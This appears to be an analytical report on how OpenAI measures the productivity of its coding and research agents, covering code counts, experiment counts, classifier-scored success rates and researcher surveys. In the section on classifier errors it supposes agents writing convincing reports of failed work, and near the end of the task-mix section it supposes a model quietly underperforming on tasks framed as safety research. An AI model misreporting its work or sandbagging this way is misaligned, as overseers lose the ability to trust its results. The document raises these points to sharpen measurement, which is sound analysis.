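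Agents are still the most plausible main cause of the fall in questions to people. Output that OpenAI classified as technical help rose as those questions fell. Better documentation would explain the fall in questions but not the rise in technical help. OpenAI employees also reported that agents were especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Their reports are anecdotal, but they are in a good position to know.

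To see how much time this might save, suppose the channel gets 30 fewer questions a day, and each used to take an hour of the asker's time and 20 minutes of the answerer's. That would save 40 hours a day, equivalent to five full-time employees, or 1 percent of a research organization of 500 people. The benefit could be much larger if some of those questions had been holding up large experiments, or smaller if researchers used to do something else while they waited for an answer.

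Fewer posts also do not mean that researchers are getting equally good answers. Support channels help maintainers find out what is wrong with a system. If twenty researchers each have an agent work around the same fault, the maintainers may never learn about it.

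## Output counts: code changes and experiments

If agents save researchers time, researchers should get more done. As evidence, OpenAI cites increases in 2026 in how much code its researchers write and how many experiments they run. OpenAI warned in September that such figures are hard to interpret. Evidence from other organizations suggests that a rising code count can reflect real extra work, but also that people struggle to review all the new code. The increase in experiments may partly reflect greater computing power, which OpenAI's researchers got in the same period as better agents.

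### Counting lines of code

In September, OpenAI wrote that researchers were contributing code faster, but it didn't quantify the increase. In November, it measured lines of code changed, which usually means lines added plus lines deleted. A researcher who replaces 1,000 lines with 100 has changed 1,100 lines, although the program is 900 lines shorter. Counting deletions is sensible because simplifying a program is work too, but the measure doesn't reflect how important a change is. Renaming a function in 400 files would count for far more than a three-line fix to a bug that had spoiled weeks of training runs.

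Line counts were never a good measure of programmers' productivity, and agents probably make them a worse one. When people typed all their own code, a long program at least took a long time to write. An agent can write a 2,000-line script in minutes, and the researcher may run it once and throw it away.

It therefore matters whether a count includes all the code that agents write or only the code that a team merges, or accepts into its shared codebase. In the appendix to the September report, OpenAI described how much code its research teams "generate", which could include many discarded scripts. Anthropic's best-known figure is for merged code. METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI models can do, cited Anthropic's report that its model Mythos had increased merged lines eightfold, but considered code production difficult to map to productivity in research and development. If productivity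 had also increased eightfold, a year of work would now take six and a half weeks, which is hard to believe for research that still has to wait for training runs.

OpenAI's infrastructure provides some separate evidence that the growth in code is real. *Scaling Git at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Pando, a new system the company built to store its source code and track changes to it. OpenAI needed the system because the size of its main code repository, and the demands on it, had grown "at a staggering pace" over the previous year. A company is unlikely to rebuild such a basic system because of a quirk in its statistics. However, agents add to the demands on a repository even when they only read it. If each new agent starts by downloading a copy of the code, a researcher who runs ten agents creates ten times the download traffic of one agent, even if nine of them change nothing.

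Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI estimated how long a person would have taken to make the changes in each of about 7,500 Codex pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they are merged. It gave three AI models the title and description, the number of lines changed in each file, the developer's notes and a sample of the code, then used the middle of their three time estimates. By this method, the mass renaming might count as half an hour and the three-line fix as two days.

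The models assess one pull request at a time, so code that appears in more than one can be counted twice. Epoch AI identified six such cases by their titles and removed them, which left the trend unchanged. More seriously, all three models might overestimate the effort behind long, padded code, and taking the median estimate wouldn't correct an error they share. Even an accurate estimate of effort doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing.

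### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use, so the results are probably better than a typical company would get.

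He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 13 after adopting AI, while those coworkers go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is 1.3 divided by 1.1, or an 18 percent increase rather than 30 percent. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because early adopters already submitted far more pull requests than their coworkers before they adopted, by nearly two standard deviations. The same problem would affect any comparison between OpenAI's heaviest agent users and everyone else.

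Economists call this design staggered difference-in-differences, "staggered" because people adopt at different times. The baseline model in the paper is:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of pull requests that developer i wrote in month t, and α is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, Post is 1 in months after the mandate and 0 otherwise, and ε is what the model doesn't explain. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of adoption, and because the model uses logarithms, a value of 0.11 would mean about 12 percent more pull requests.

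Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and then kept rising with continued use. The company's output did not come close to doubling until April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger, and more of them contained new features and bug fixes rather than routine changes, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

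This is fairly strong evidence that more code can mean more work done, even at a company where the count was the target and people had a reason to inflate it. The size of the effect is less certain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. With strict controls for the calendar month, He and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.5 times at the level of use they observed. Even a doubling is far below Anthropic's eightfold increase, although pull requests and lines of code are different units, and the developers studied were mostly using older models.

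The extra code still needed review, and each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The added pull requests were larger, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Within months of the mandate, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were. When people did review code, they increasingly approved it without comment.

Code quality did not obviously suffer, as developers had to undo or repair merged changes no more often than before. But this measure only counts problems that somebody notices, and people who approve code without comment may notice fewer of them. Bugs in research code can also be harder to notice. Customers often complain about a bug in a business application, but a bug in an evaluation may only make a model's score a little too high, which researchers could easily mistake for progress.

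Review also became a larger part of the job for people who build coding agents, whose work is closer to that of OpenAI's researchers. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (SE stands for software engineering), Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them at 12 organizations and then surveyed another 80 practitioners. As code became easier to produce, the practitioners put more of their effort into reviewing it and evaluating the agents' behavior. They described a growing "comprehension debt", in which agents add code to a system faster than anyone can understand it. They also had trouble finding adequate measures of productivity.

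These are opinions rather than measurements, and the survey recruited 55 of its 80 respondents through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, so it is weaker evidence about the leading labs than the interviews are. But the opinions are consistent with the records from the software company. If review at OpenAI became harder in the same way, its code count would rise while its researchers spent more of their day reading code they did not write.

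### Open-source projects before and after agents

Gains from agents may also depend on which tools people used before. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied this in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, using open-source projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They counted a project as adopting agents from the first month in which an agent wrote one of its pull requests. They then separated projects that showed no sign of an earlier AI tool from those that had already used an AI-assisted code editor (an IDE), and matched these projects with others of similar age, activity and growth for comparison.

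The 401 projects without an earlier tool were matched with 606 others, and the 117 that had used an AI editor were matched with 73. The table shows each group's average monthly change after adopting agents, relative to its matched projects. A commit is a saved set of changes, and static-analysis warnings come from a program that checks code for likely faults without running it.

| Outcome | No earlier AI tool | AI editor first |
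|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

In projects new to AI, lines added rose about twice as much as commits did, because each commit became roughly 30 percent longer. A company that counts lines would therefore measure about twice the increase that it would by counting commits, for the same change in how people work. Relative to the matched projects, lines added more than tripled in the month of adoption but were only 49 to 109 percent higher in the following six months.

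Projects that already used an AI editor gained almost nothing on average. They had a small burst of extra commits around adoption, but by the sixth month they were adding about 61 percent fewer lines than expected. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 117 projects and 73 matches, and neither average differs reliably from zero.

The evidence that agents made the code worse is mixed. In projects new to AI, the increases in warnings and complexity are both statistically significant. In the other projects, only the increase in complexity is significant, and complexity was already elevated two months before the first pull request from an agent, so something else must explain part of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge early differences of this kind as a limitation.

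The software company is a better guide to OpenAI than the open-source projects in the study, since it also had paid staff, a strong push to use AI and generous access to it. Some of its developers had used an AI editor before they got agents, and the company's output still kept rising for months. OpenAI's researchers had AI tools long before 2026, as did the projects that gained little, but those small gains don't show that OpenAI's extra code is illusory. Most projects in the study adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, also can't easily find more time for review when agents send them more code.

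### Experiments per active experimenter

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research than the number of lines of code. Experiments per active experimenter reached an all-time high in August, but OpenAI did not say in the text how much the number had risen, so the record could be a few percent above the previous one or several times as high.

The number of experiments almost certainly grew much less than agent use. Median agent use in OpenAI's research department grew 56-fold. If experiments had grown as much, a researcher who used to run two a week would be running more than a hundred, and OpenAI would hardly have said only that the number "has increased".

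The September report also doesn't specify what counts as one experiment. Suppose an agent tries 20 values to find the best learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. This could count as one experiment or 20. If a run crashes and the agent restarts it three times, the total could be one or four. Agents make these searches and restarts easier, so the count could rise without researchers testing any more ideas.

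The figure is experiments per active experimenter, so hiring more researchers who work at the same rate would not raise it. An active experimenter is presumably someone who ran at least one experiment in the period. Agents, or restrictions on them, can change who meets this definition, and so change the figure.

In a hypothetical lab, 100 people run 10 experiments each, for a total of 1,000. Agents then make experiments so easy that 50 infrastructure engineers and project managers start running two each. The total rises 10 percent to 1,100, but the average per active experimenter falls from 10 to 7.3 because 150 people now run experiments. The average would therefore understate what agents contributed.

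The average number of experiments per active experimenter can also rise while research slows down. For example, if 70 people in a lab run 13 experiments each and 30 run three each, the lab runs 1,000 experiments, or 10 per person. If the 30 occasional experimenters stop, the total falls 9 percent to 910, but the average among those still active rises 30 percent to 13.

Something like this could have happened at OpenAI in August, when new security restrictions made experiments harder to set up. Researchers who ran only a few experiments may have waited until the rules settled, while those who depended on them may have reorganized their work and continued. OpenAI could easily check this by publishing the total number of experiments and the number of active experimenters alongside the ratio.

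The restrictions may have affected the count in other ways. OpenAI noted that from 20 July to 6 August, most of the computing power in its reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Any such runs in the first days of August would add to that month's count, though they did little to make models more capable. The later shift of computing power from Astra to other models could also have raised the count, if those models were smaller and the same chips could run more experiments. These effects would not explain the increase earlier in the year, but they are a reason not to read much into the August record by itself.

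### More chips or better agents

The number of experiments was correlated with the adoption of Codex, but OpenAI noted that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. This growth is the main alternative explanation for the rise in experiments. With twice as many chips, researchers could run twice as many experiments of the same size without help from agents, so the correlation alone doesn't show that Codex caused the rise.

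The ratio can be split into two parts:

experiments per experimenter = computing power per experimenter × experiments per unit of computing power

If computing power per experimenter grew by 50 percent and experiments per experimenter doubled, then experiments per unit of computing power grew by a third (2 divided by 1.5 is 1.33). Agents might account for that increase by writing code for small tests that researchers previously had no time for, or by stopping failing runs early. But researchers may also have switched to smaller experiments for reasons unrelated to agents.

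OpenAI could make a rough comparison with its older data, which starts in January 2025, a year before agent use rose sharply in the research organization. If experiments per unit of computing power were flat through 2025 and began to rise in early 2026, agents would be a more plausible cause than if the figure had been rising steadily since the start. But other things also changed in 2026, including the models that researchers were experimenting on.

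A staggered comparison like the one at the software company would be better, and OpenAI could improve on it by randomizing the order of adoption. When a new model is ready in Codex, half of the research teams would get it immediately and the other half a month later, with every team's computing budget fixed in advance. If the first half ran 20 percent more experiments that month than the second half, the extra computing power OpenAI had bought since 2025 could not explain the difference.

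Such a test should fix the computing power each team is allotted, not the amount it uses. An agent that restarts a crashed run overnight uses chips that would otherwise have sat idle until somebody came in. OpenAI would miss that contribution if it compared only teams that had used the same number of chip-hours. The test would also miss slower benefits, since developers at the software company needed about nine months of use to double their output.

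Experiments could also level off while agent use keeps climbing. At the monthly doubling Emberson estimated, two months of flat experiment counts would mean researchers were using four times as much agent time per experiment, valued at list prices. They might be wasting it, or they might lack the spare chips to run more experiments. They might also be using agents to plan each experiment more carefully, check the code and analyze the results in more depth, so research could be improving even if the number of experiments stayed flat. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to report how many experiments gave a clear answer and how many led to a change in one of its core models.

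## Success rates and human intervention on delegated tasks

Counts of tokens, code and experiments go up even when an agent fails and tries again, so OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes reported that by October 2026, agents completed without human intervention almost half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and about a third of those that would take four to eight. Both shares had at least doubled since March. But researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so these figures may overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

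### How OpenAI scores a session

OpenAI uses an AI system it calls an agentic classifier to read and label records of researchers' sessions with agents. According to a reply from OpenAI's side in the LessWrong discussion, the team drew a random sample of 2 percent of conversations from 1 January to 31 July. For each task, the classifier estimates how long a person would have needed and assesses whether the agent succeeded. It also counts interventions, the times the researcher stepped in to steer the agent.

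Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why the same evaluation gives different scores on two clusters, and to fix it. The agent attributes the difference to random variation. The researcher replies that the random seed is fixed and suggests comparing software versions. The agent then finds and corrects a version mismatch, and the scores agree. The classifier might estimate that a person would have needed three hours, which puts the task in the two-to-four-hour band. The task counts as a success because the scores now match, but not as an unassisted success, because the researcher's hint counts as one intervention.

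OpenAI uses the time a task would take a person as a rough proxy for its difficulty. Copying 500 labels into a spreadsheet, for example, can take a person all afternoon but is trivial for an agent. The times are also estimates, because nobody times a person on the same task, and a wrong estimate puts a task in the wrong band.

Misclassifying task length could distort a trend in success rates. Suppose a band contains 100 tasks and agents complete 25 of them. A new model then writes longer code, which leads the classifier to mistake 30 one-hour tasks for three-hour ones and add them to the band. If agents complete 21 of those 30, the band's success rate rises from 25 to 35 percent, even though the agents have not improved.

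OpenAI reported success only for tasks where it could find a "ground truth outcome", and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. In machine learning, ground truth is the known right answer that people check a system's output against. For a delegated task, it might be a test that passes or a crashed job that runs again.

The effect of excluding uncertain sessions from the success rate depends on how many there are. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported rate is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in the work closest to science. Checking that a script runs is easy, but it may take weeks to learn whether an agent's explanation of a strange result is correct. The published rates therefore mostly describe delegated work that is easy to check.

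OpenAI also left points off its chart of success over time if they represented fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users. The user limit is stricter, since 50 users have at least 50 sessions between them unless they share sessions. It keeps a few heavy users from determining the rate for a whole band, which is a real risk because agent use at the company is so unequal.

It doesn't remove much random noise, however. With 50 sessions and a true success rate of 40 percent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a monthly figure could easily be 10 points too high or too low. With 500 sessions, the standard error is about 2 points. A rise that continues over several months and appears in several bands is much more convincing than a jump between two consecutive months.

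### What classifier errors would do

In the appendix to the September report, OpenAI wrote that success rates could be more useful than counts of code but "are complex to develop and validate". The obvious way to validate the classifier is to have researchers judge a sample of their own sessions and compare their answers with its labels. Two error rates matter in such a comparison, and they enter the measured success rate like this:

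measured success = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here, s is the true share of tasks that succeed, a is the share of successes that the classifier labels correctly, and b is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

If the error rates stay constant, they make real progress look smaller. With a at 90 percent and b at 20 percent, a true improvement from 20 to 50 percent would appear as one from 34 to 55 percent.

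Errors that change over time are more worrying. Suppose the true success rate stays at 25 percent, but agents get better at writing convincing reports of failed work, so b rises from 10 to 30 percent. Measured success then rises from 30 to 45 percent with no real improvement. A passing test or a restarted job protects against this better than the agent's own account. This is a good reason to leave out uncertain cases, even though doing so makes the sample less representative.

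The classifier's estimates of human time need a separate check. OpenAI could ask experienced researchers to do a few dozen of the tasks without AI and compare their times with the estimates. This would take a lot of researcher time, more than four working weeks for 30 six-hour tasks, but it would show whether tasks in each band take people as long as the band's name suggests.

### More success, with a lot of steering

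OpenAI reported in September that agents' success rates on delegated tasks "generally increased across several difficulty buckets" from January to July. They may not have increased in every bucket or every month. The company added that agents still needed significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks. In the last six months covered, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

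OpenAI published two charts of success rates, one by month and one by task length, with different bands and different numbers. When a LessWrong reader asked why they did not match, the reply from OpenAI's side was that the task-length chart averages over January to July, so its rates differ from those of any single month. Such an average is also lower than the latest rate when success is rising. For example, if success rose steadily from 20 percent in January to 50 percent in July, the average would be 35 percent.

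The finding about interventions covers successful tasks only. It does not give the share of all four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed alone, which also depends on how many succeeded:

unassisted success = success × share of successes with no intervention

If agents succeed at 60 percent of tasks, and 45 percent of those successes involve no intervention, the unassisted success rate is 27 percent. Agents that succeed at only 30 percent of tasks, but need no intervention in 90 percent of those successes, would have the same rate. The first group would complete twice as many tasks but need more of a researcher's attention.

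As expected, longer tasks need more steering, even when an agent is equally reliable at every step. Suppose an agent has an 85 percent chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work without a correction. It would finish a three-hour task alone about 61 percent of the time and a six-hour task about 38 percent of the time, so most six-hour tasks would need at least one intervention.

An intervention can be anything from "use the other dataset" to an hour spent explaining why the approach is wrong. A count of tasks with at least one intervention does not distinguish between these. The timing of interventions can affect researchers' time as much as the number does. If an agent gets stuck on a missing file name ten minutes after the researcher goes home, it can go without making progress until morning.

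The session record can also miss help from researchers. If a researcher opens the agent's file and fixes the last bug by hand, the conversation might not show it, and the classifier could record an unassisted success when the program passes its test. The classifier could also count an intervention when the researcher only states a preference, such as a different color for a chart, that the agent didn't need to complete the task. The first error lowers the measured intervention rate and the second raises it, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to cancel out.

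### Unassisted success from March to October

In November, OpenAI concentrated on unassisted success. EconoTimes gave these estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Success rates in the two bands rose by 23 and 22 percentage points, but the longer tasks had started lower, so their success rate rose 2.7-fold.

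OpenAI used an updated methodology for this comparison, so extending the September chart with the October figures would be a mistake. A jump between them could come from the new method. The March and October figures within the November report should be comparable, as long as the classifier makes the same kinds of errors on newer agents as on older ones.

In October, agents completed 35 percent of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band without help. The other 65 percent included both failures and tasks that agents completed with help. If half of all successes in that band still involved an intervention, as in the September data, the total success rate would be about 70 percent; if interventions had become rarer, it would be lower. The rise in unassisted success could therefore come from agents completing more tasks, completing the same tasks with less help, or both.

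The rates also apply only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers usually do a task themselves if they think an agent will be useless at it, and those tasks are not counted. The page title of Udinmwen's article omits this condition, giving the result as 46 percent of "multi-hour research tasks". If researchers delegated only a tenth of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would be completing less than 5 percent of all such tasks on their own.

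For this reason, the figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research and development its model Claude leads. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI's measure counts only tasks in which nobody stepped in. A lab could score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's if its researchers delegated very little work but chose suitable tasks.

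### Monitoring runs and writing serving code

The rate at which agents succeeded without human help varied much more by the type of work than by its length. EconoTimes reported that the rate from 1 August to 18 October was 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing code for model inference and serving.

Monitoring a training run means watching measurements and logs while a model trains. The most important measurement is usually the loss, which measures the model's errors on its training data and should fall over time. A spike in the loss may come from bad data or a numerical fault, and a drop in training speed may mean a chip has failed. An agent can check the latest figures at intervals and alert a researcher when something looks wrong. With permission, it could also restart the run from a saved copy. Monitoring is tedious for people, particularly at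 night, and the instructions hardly change from one run to the next.

A success rate of 79 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often something was wrong. If 79 of 100 runs were healthy, a program that always reported "no problem" would also be right 79 percent of the time while missing all 21 faults. OpenAI's agents are surely better than that, but separate success rates for healthy and faulty runs would measure their ability much better. A missed fault may waste days of computing time, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a researcher's time.

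The code that runs a finished model for users has to split the model across many chips, combine requests that arrive at slightly different times, and store intermediate results for each conversation in limited memory. It must be fast as well as correct. A change can pass every test on one machine and then fail when thousands of people use the system at once, or it can work correctly but make every answer 5 percent more expensive. Agents may also find such code hard to test, because testing can require the same hardware and traffic as the real service.

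The summary attached to Udinmwen's article states that agents fail "75% of complex inference coding tasks". This is a misreading, because 25 percent is the rate of success without human intervention, and some of the other tasks may have needed only a short correction. The gap between 79 and 25 percent may also partly reflect task length. The coverage gives no human-time band for either figure, but checking a run could be a much shorter job than rewriting part of a serving system.

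Agents can be worth using even if they succeed only 25 percent of the time. For example, a researcher might delegate a task that would take three hours to do alone, spending 10 minutes writing the instructions and 15 minutes checking the result. If the agent's failures are worthless, delegating saves an average of 45 minutes of work and takes 25. If checking takes 40 minutes instead, delegating takes 50 minutes, and the researcher would do better to do the task alone. Checking could easily take that long for serving code, where mistakes are subtle and affect many users.

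### The task mix

Because the rates differ so much by type of work, overall success can rise when researchers delegate different tasks. Take a lab whose agents do only two things, monitoring runs and writing serving code, and let m be the share of delegated tasks that are monitoring:

overall success = m × 79% + (1 − m) × 25%

If monitoring rises from 30 to 70 percent of tasks, overall success rises from about 41 to about 63 percent, even though the agents have not improved at either job. The lab could report a gain of 22 points, nearly the same as the gains OpenAI reported between March and October.

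If the agents improve while the mix of tasks changes, applying the old mix to the new success rates separates the two effects. The figures below are hypothetical, except for the 79 and 25 percent.

| | Share monitoring | Success, monitoring | Success, serving code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30% | 60% | 15% | 28.5% |
| October | 70% | 79% | 25% | 62.8% |
| October rates, March mix | 30% | 79% | 25% | 41.2% |

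In this example, overall success rises by about 34 points, of which about 13 come from improvement in the agents and about 22 from the new mix. OpenAI has the data to do this calculation for its real categories, and could publish the result without revealing what its researchers are working on.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may now be giving agents different tasks, in which case better agents would not explain all of the rise. The Rundown AI noted that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. Better choices benefit the lab, since researchers who have learned which tasks to do themselves waste less time on failed attempts, but they aren't evidence that the models have become more capable.

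A shift in the mix of work probably does not explain the whole rise. In the example, each 10-point increase in monitoring's share adds only 5.4 points to overall success, so a 23-point gain would require a shift of about 43 points. OpenAI's comparison holds task length roughly constant, so a shift that large would have to occur within both length bands in seven months, which seems unlikely. The classified tokens show that monitoring grew notably this year, but not how much its share rose. Researchers may also have become more selective within each type of work, for instance by delegating only the simplest changes to serving code. A comparison of broad categories would miss the resulting rise in success.

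The figures may well understate the improvement, too. People usually give harder work to colleagues who prove reliable. If researchers did the same with agents, the tasks in the October sample would be harder than those in March, and the agents would have had to improve just to keep the same success rate. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. The bands roughly control for length, but a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult.

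A more direct test would be to run the October agents on a few hundred tasks from March, with the code and data restored to their state at the time. OpenAI would have to remove any later solutions that the agents could find and copy. It would also need rules for when a researcher may step in, because nobody in October would be waiting for the results of a task from March. The test would measure how much better the agents had become at the work researchers used to give them, but it would not measure their performance on newer kinds of work.

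Agents might also perform differently depending on what they are told a task is for. Suppose a model completed 30 percent of a set of coding tasks when the instructions described them as work on making models more capable, but only 20 percent when the same tasks were described as safety research, and gave no sign that it was doing worse work. An average over all research tasks would hide this gap, and a reader who saw only the lower figure might wrongly conclude that the model could not do better.

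### Has OpenAI built a research intern?

OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, or 24 hours of work if that means three eight-hour days. The longest tasks for which OpenAI gave a figure in the text of its September report were in the four-to-eight-hour band, and the November rates reported by EconoTimes and The Rundown AI stop there too. Because these figures cover tasks of at most one working day, they do not directly measure performance on the multi-day tasks in the definition.

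The argument for accepting the claim rests partly on the words "under human direction". A human intern who finishes a three-day project after four conversations with a supervisor has still done the project. By the same standard, OpenAI can count tasks in which a researcher intervened, and judging the system by its low rates of unassisted success is too strict. The definition also requires only that the system can do such tasks, and an agent that completes a third of day-long tasks without help can probably complete some three-day tasks with help.

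Outside the company, Epoch AI also found evidence of multi-day work in Codex's public code. It estimated that on a small but growing fraction of contributor-days (one person's output on one day), a developer's merged changes would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, or more than three eight-hour workdays.

This supports the claim less than it seems to. An agent that could complete ten unrelated changes of two and a half hours each, 25 hours in total, might still fail at a single 25-hour project. The total also includes the developers' own work. Building Codex, a software product, is also different from investigating why a model behaves as it does.

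Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) disputes OpenAI's claim. It objects that OpenAI graded its own work and that the definition is modest, covering only well-defined tasks that last days rather than months, with a person steering. It also describes OpenAI's evidence as mostly about spending, which is a little unfair because the September report also included success rates, and these are much better evidence than token spending. But the success data ended in July and showed that agents needed help with most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

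Extrapolating from the later figures gives estimates too far apart to settle the matter. If the typical task takes three hours in the shorter band and six in the longer one, then doubling the length reduced unassisted success in October by about a quarter, from 46 to 35 percent. If each further doubling had the same effect, agents would complete about 20 percent of 24-hour tasks alone. But if a 24-hour task is more like four six-hour tasks in a row, each with a 35 percent chance of success, they would complete only 1.5 percent. Help from a researcher would raise either figure, but the published data aren't enough to work out by how much.

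OpenAI's claim is therefore believable if it means that agents sometimes complete multi-day tasks with a researcher's help. The published rates do not support the claim that a researcher can hand over a three-day task and usually get it back finished, which is how many people will understand the word "intern". Multi-day tasks may be too rare to measure with a 2 percent sample. A monthly point needs 50 sampled sessions, which means roughly 2,500 actual ones, and few researchers may delegate work that long. OpenAI could fix this by classifying every multi-day session it can find.

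## Surveys and interviews with OpenAI researchers

Success rates describe single tasks, and an agent can complete many tasks without helping a team much. For its November report, OpenAI also surveyed and interviewed people about their use of AI. Survey respondents valued agents highly, but interviewees criticized the agents' research judgment. Such opinions are weak evidence about speed. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Newer experiments suggest a real speed-up, but this kind of experiment has become much harder to run.

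### Trading colleagues for agents

The survey covered 101 people. According to The Rundown AI, in a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, the most capable ones available.

The Rundown AI does not explain how OpenAI chose the 101 people, which matters more than the small sample size. If OpenAI chose them at random, the true median would probably lie between the 41st and 61st answers, ranked by size. But if people who like agents were more likely to respond, a survey of 1,000 people would have the same bias.

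The question measures how much people value agents compared with their colleagues. It has an advantage over simply asking people how much faster they work, because respondents have to think about what they would sacrifice. But converting the answer into a speed-up requires an assumption about how a team's output depends on its size. Suppose output is proportional to Nᵅ, where N is the number of people, and agents multiply output by g. If 40 percent is the most a respondent would give up, the smaller team with agents should produce as much as the full team without them:

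g × (0.6N)ᵅ = Nᵅ, so g = (1/0.6)ᵅ

The same survey answer is consistent with different values of g, depending on α. If α is 1, twice as many people produce twice as much, and g is 1.67, a gain of 67 percent. If α is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips, g is 1.29, a gain of 29 percent.

The calculation also treats everyone on the team as equally productive. A respondent who imagines choosing which colleagues to lose would probably give up the least productive ones. If those 40 percent contribute 20 percent of the team's output, agents would only have to raise the others' output by a quarter to make up for the loss.

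Respondents could also have understood the trade in different ways. Losing four colleagues for three months is a much smaller loss than losing them permanently. And if respondents compared frontier agents with last year's agents rather than with having no agents, their answers would measure only the value of the improvement since last year.

Three months is also a short time to adjust to losing agents. The Rundown AI reported that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents in October. If they suddenly lost those agents, they would have to reorganize their work and do more of it by hand. Their output might fall sharply at first and then partly recover, so keeping agents for the next three months could be worth more than their long-run contribution.

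Since nobody who answers loses a colleague, some people may name a higher figure than they would accept in practice. Others may name a lower one because they like their coworkers or don't want to give their employer an argument for layoffs.

The 40 percent figure seems less extravagant when compared with the price of agents. If a researcher again costs a hypothetical $600,000 a year, or $2,400 per working day, a team of ten that gives up four people saves $9,600 a day. If the other six each use agents at the October median of $2,400 a day, their use comes to $14,400 a day at list prices. On these numbers, the team would be willing to pay only two-thirds of the list price for its agents. But if running them costs OpenAI a third of the list price, or $4,800 a day, the company would save money on the trade.

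### Where researchers' time went

OpenAI's November figures on time allocation by research area, reported by EconoTimes, show that workweeks spent on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January through September. The rise could mean that agents freed researchers to work on safety, but OpenAI also had more safety work to do.

OpenAI wrote in September that it had raised its safety and alignment standards and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. After the Hugging Face incident, it also expanded its monitoring and did more red-teaming of its research environments (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses). This work takes people's time, whether or not agents save time elsewhere.

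Hiring could also account for some of the increase. If the whole research organization had grown by 40 percent over the same months, a 77 percent rise in safety workweeks would mean safety's share of the total had grown by only about a quarter.

For questions about speed, a breakdown of researchers' time by activity, such as coding, reviewing and planning, would be more useful than a count by research area. Suppose agents cut a researcher's coding from 20 hours a week to 8, but reviewing rises from 4 hours to 12. The researcher gains only 4 hours a week, because 8 of the 12 hours saved on coding go to reviewing. A count by research area would not show this change, because the researcher is still working on the same subject.

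### Judgment, "AI slop" and the source of ideas

Interviewees criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", a common term for poor material that AI produces in bulk. Research judgment includes deciding which odd results deserve a second experiment and suspecting a bug when a result looks too good. An agent with poor judgment might run 30 variations of an experiment that a good researcher would have dropped after two, then write a long report on all of them.

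These complaints are fairly credible because OpenAI employees have little reason to exaggerate the faults of a product their company sells. They also fit the September report, in which people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. But a researcher can find an agent's proposals tiresome and still rely on it to write the code, so the complaints don't show that agents are useless for research.

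OpenAI also asked where ideas came from. Interviewees said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. This could be an important change, because agents that contribute ideas as well as labor could eventually take over the part of research that people do best.

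The Rundown AI's account omits how many people were interviewed and how OpenAI sampled the ideas. Both affect how much can be concluded from the GPT-6 Astra finding. If OpenAI had drawn 10 ideas at random and interviewees had credited people with all of them, agents could still have been responsible for up to about 26 percent of all the ideas behind the model, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 30 ideas, the upper limit would be about 10 percent.

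The two findings may also differ because of how OpenAI collected them. A sample of ideas includes ordinary ones, while "key insights" sounds like a selection of the most memorable. If interviewees had been asked for the best example of an agent's help with GPT-6 Astra, they might have thought of one. The findings also differ in timing. OpenAI was already restricting work on Astra in early August, so many of the ideas behind it probably date from the spring or earlier, when agents were weaker and researchers used them much less.

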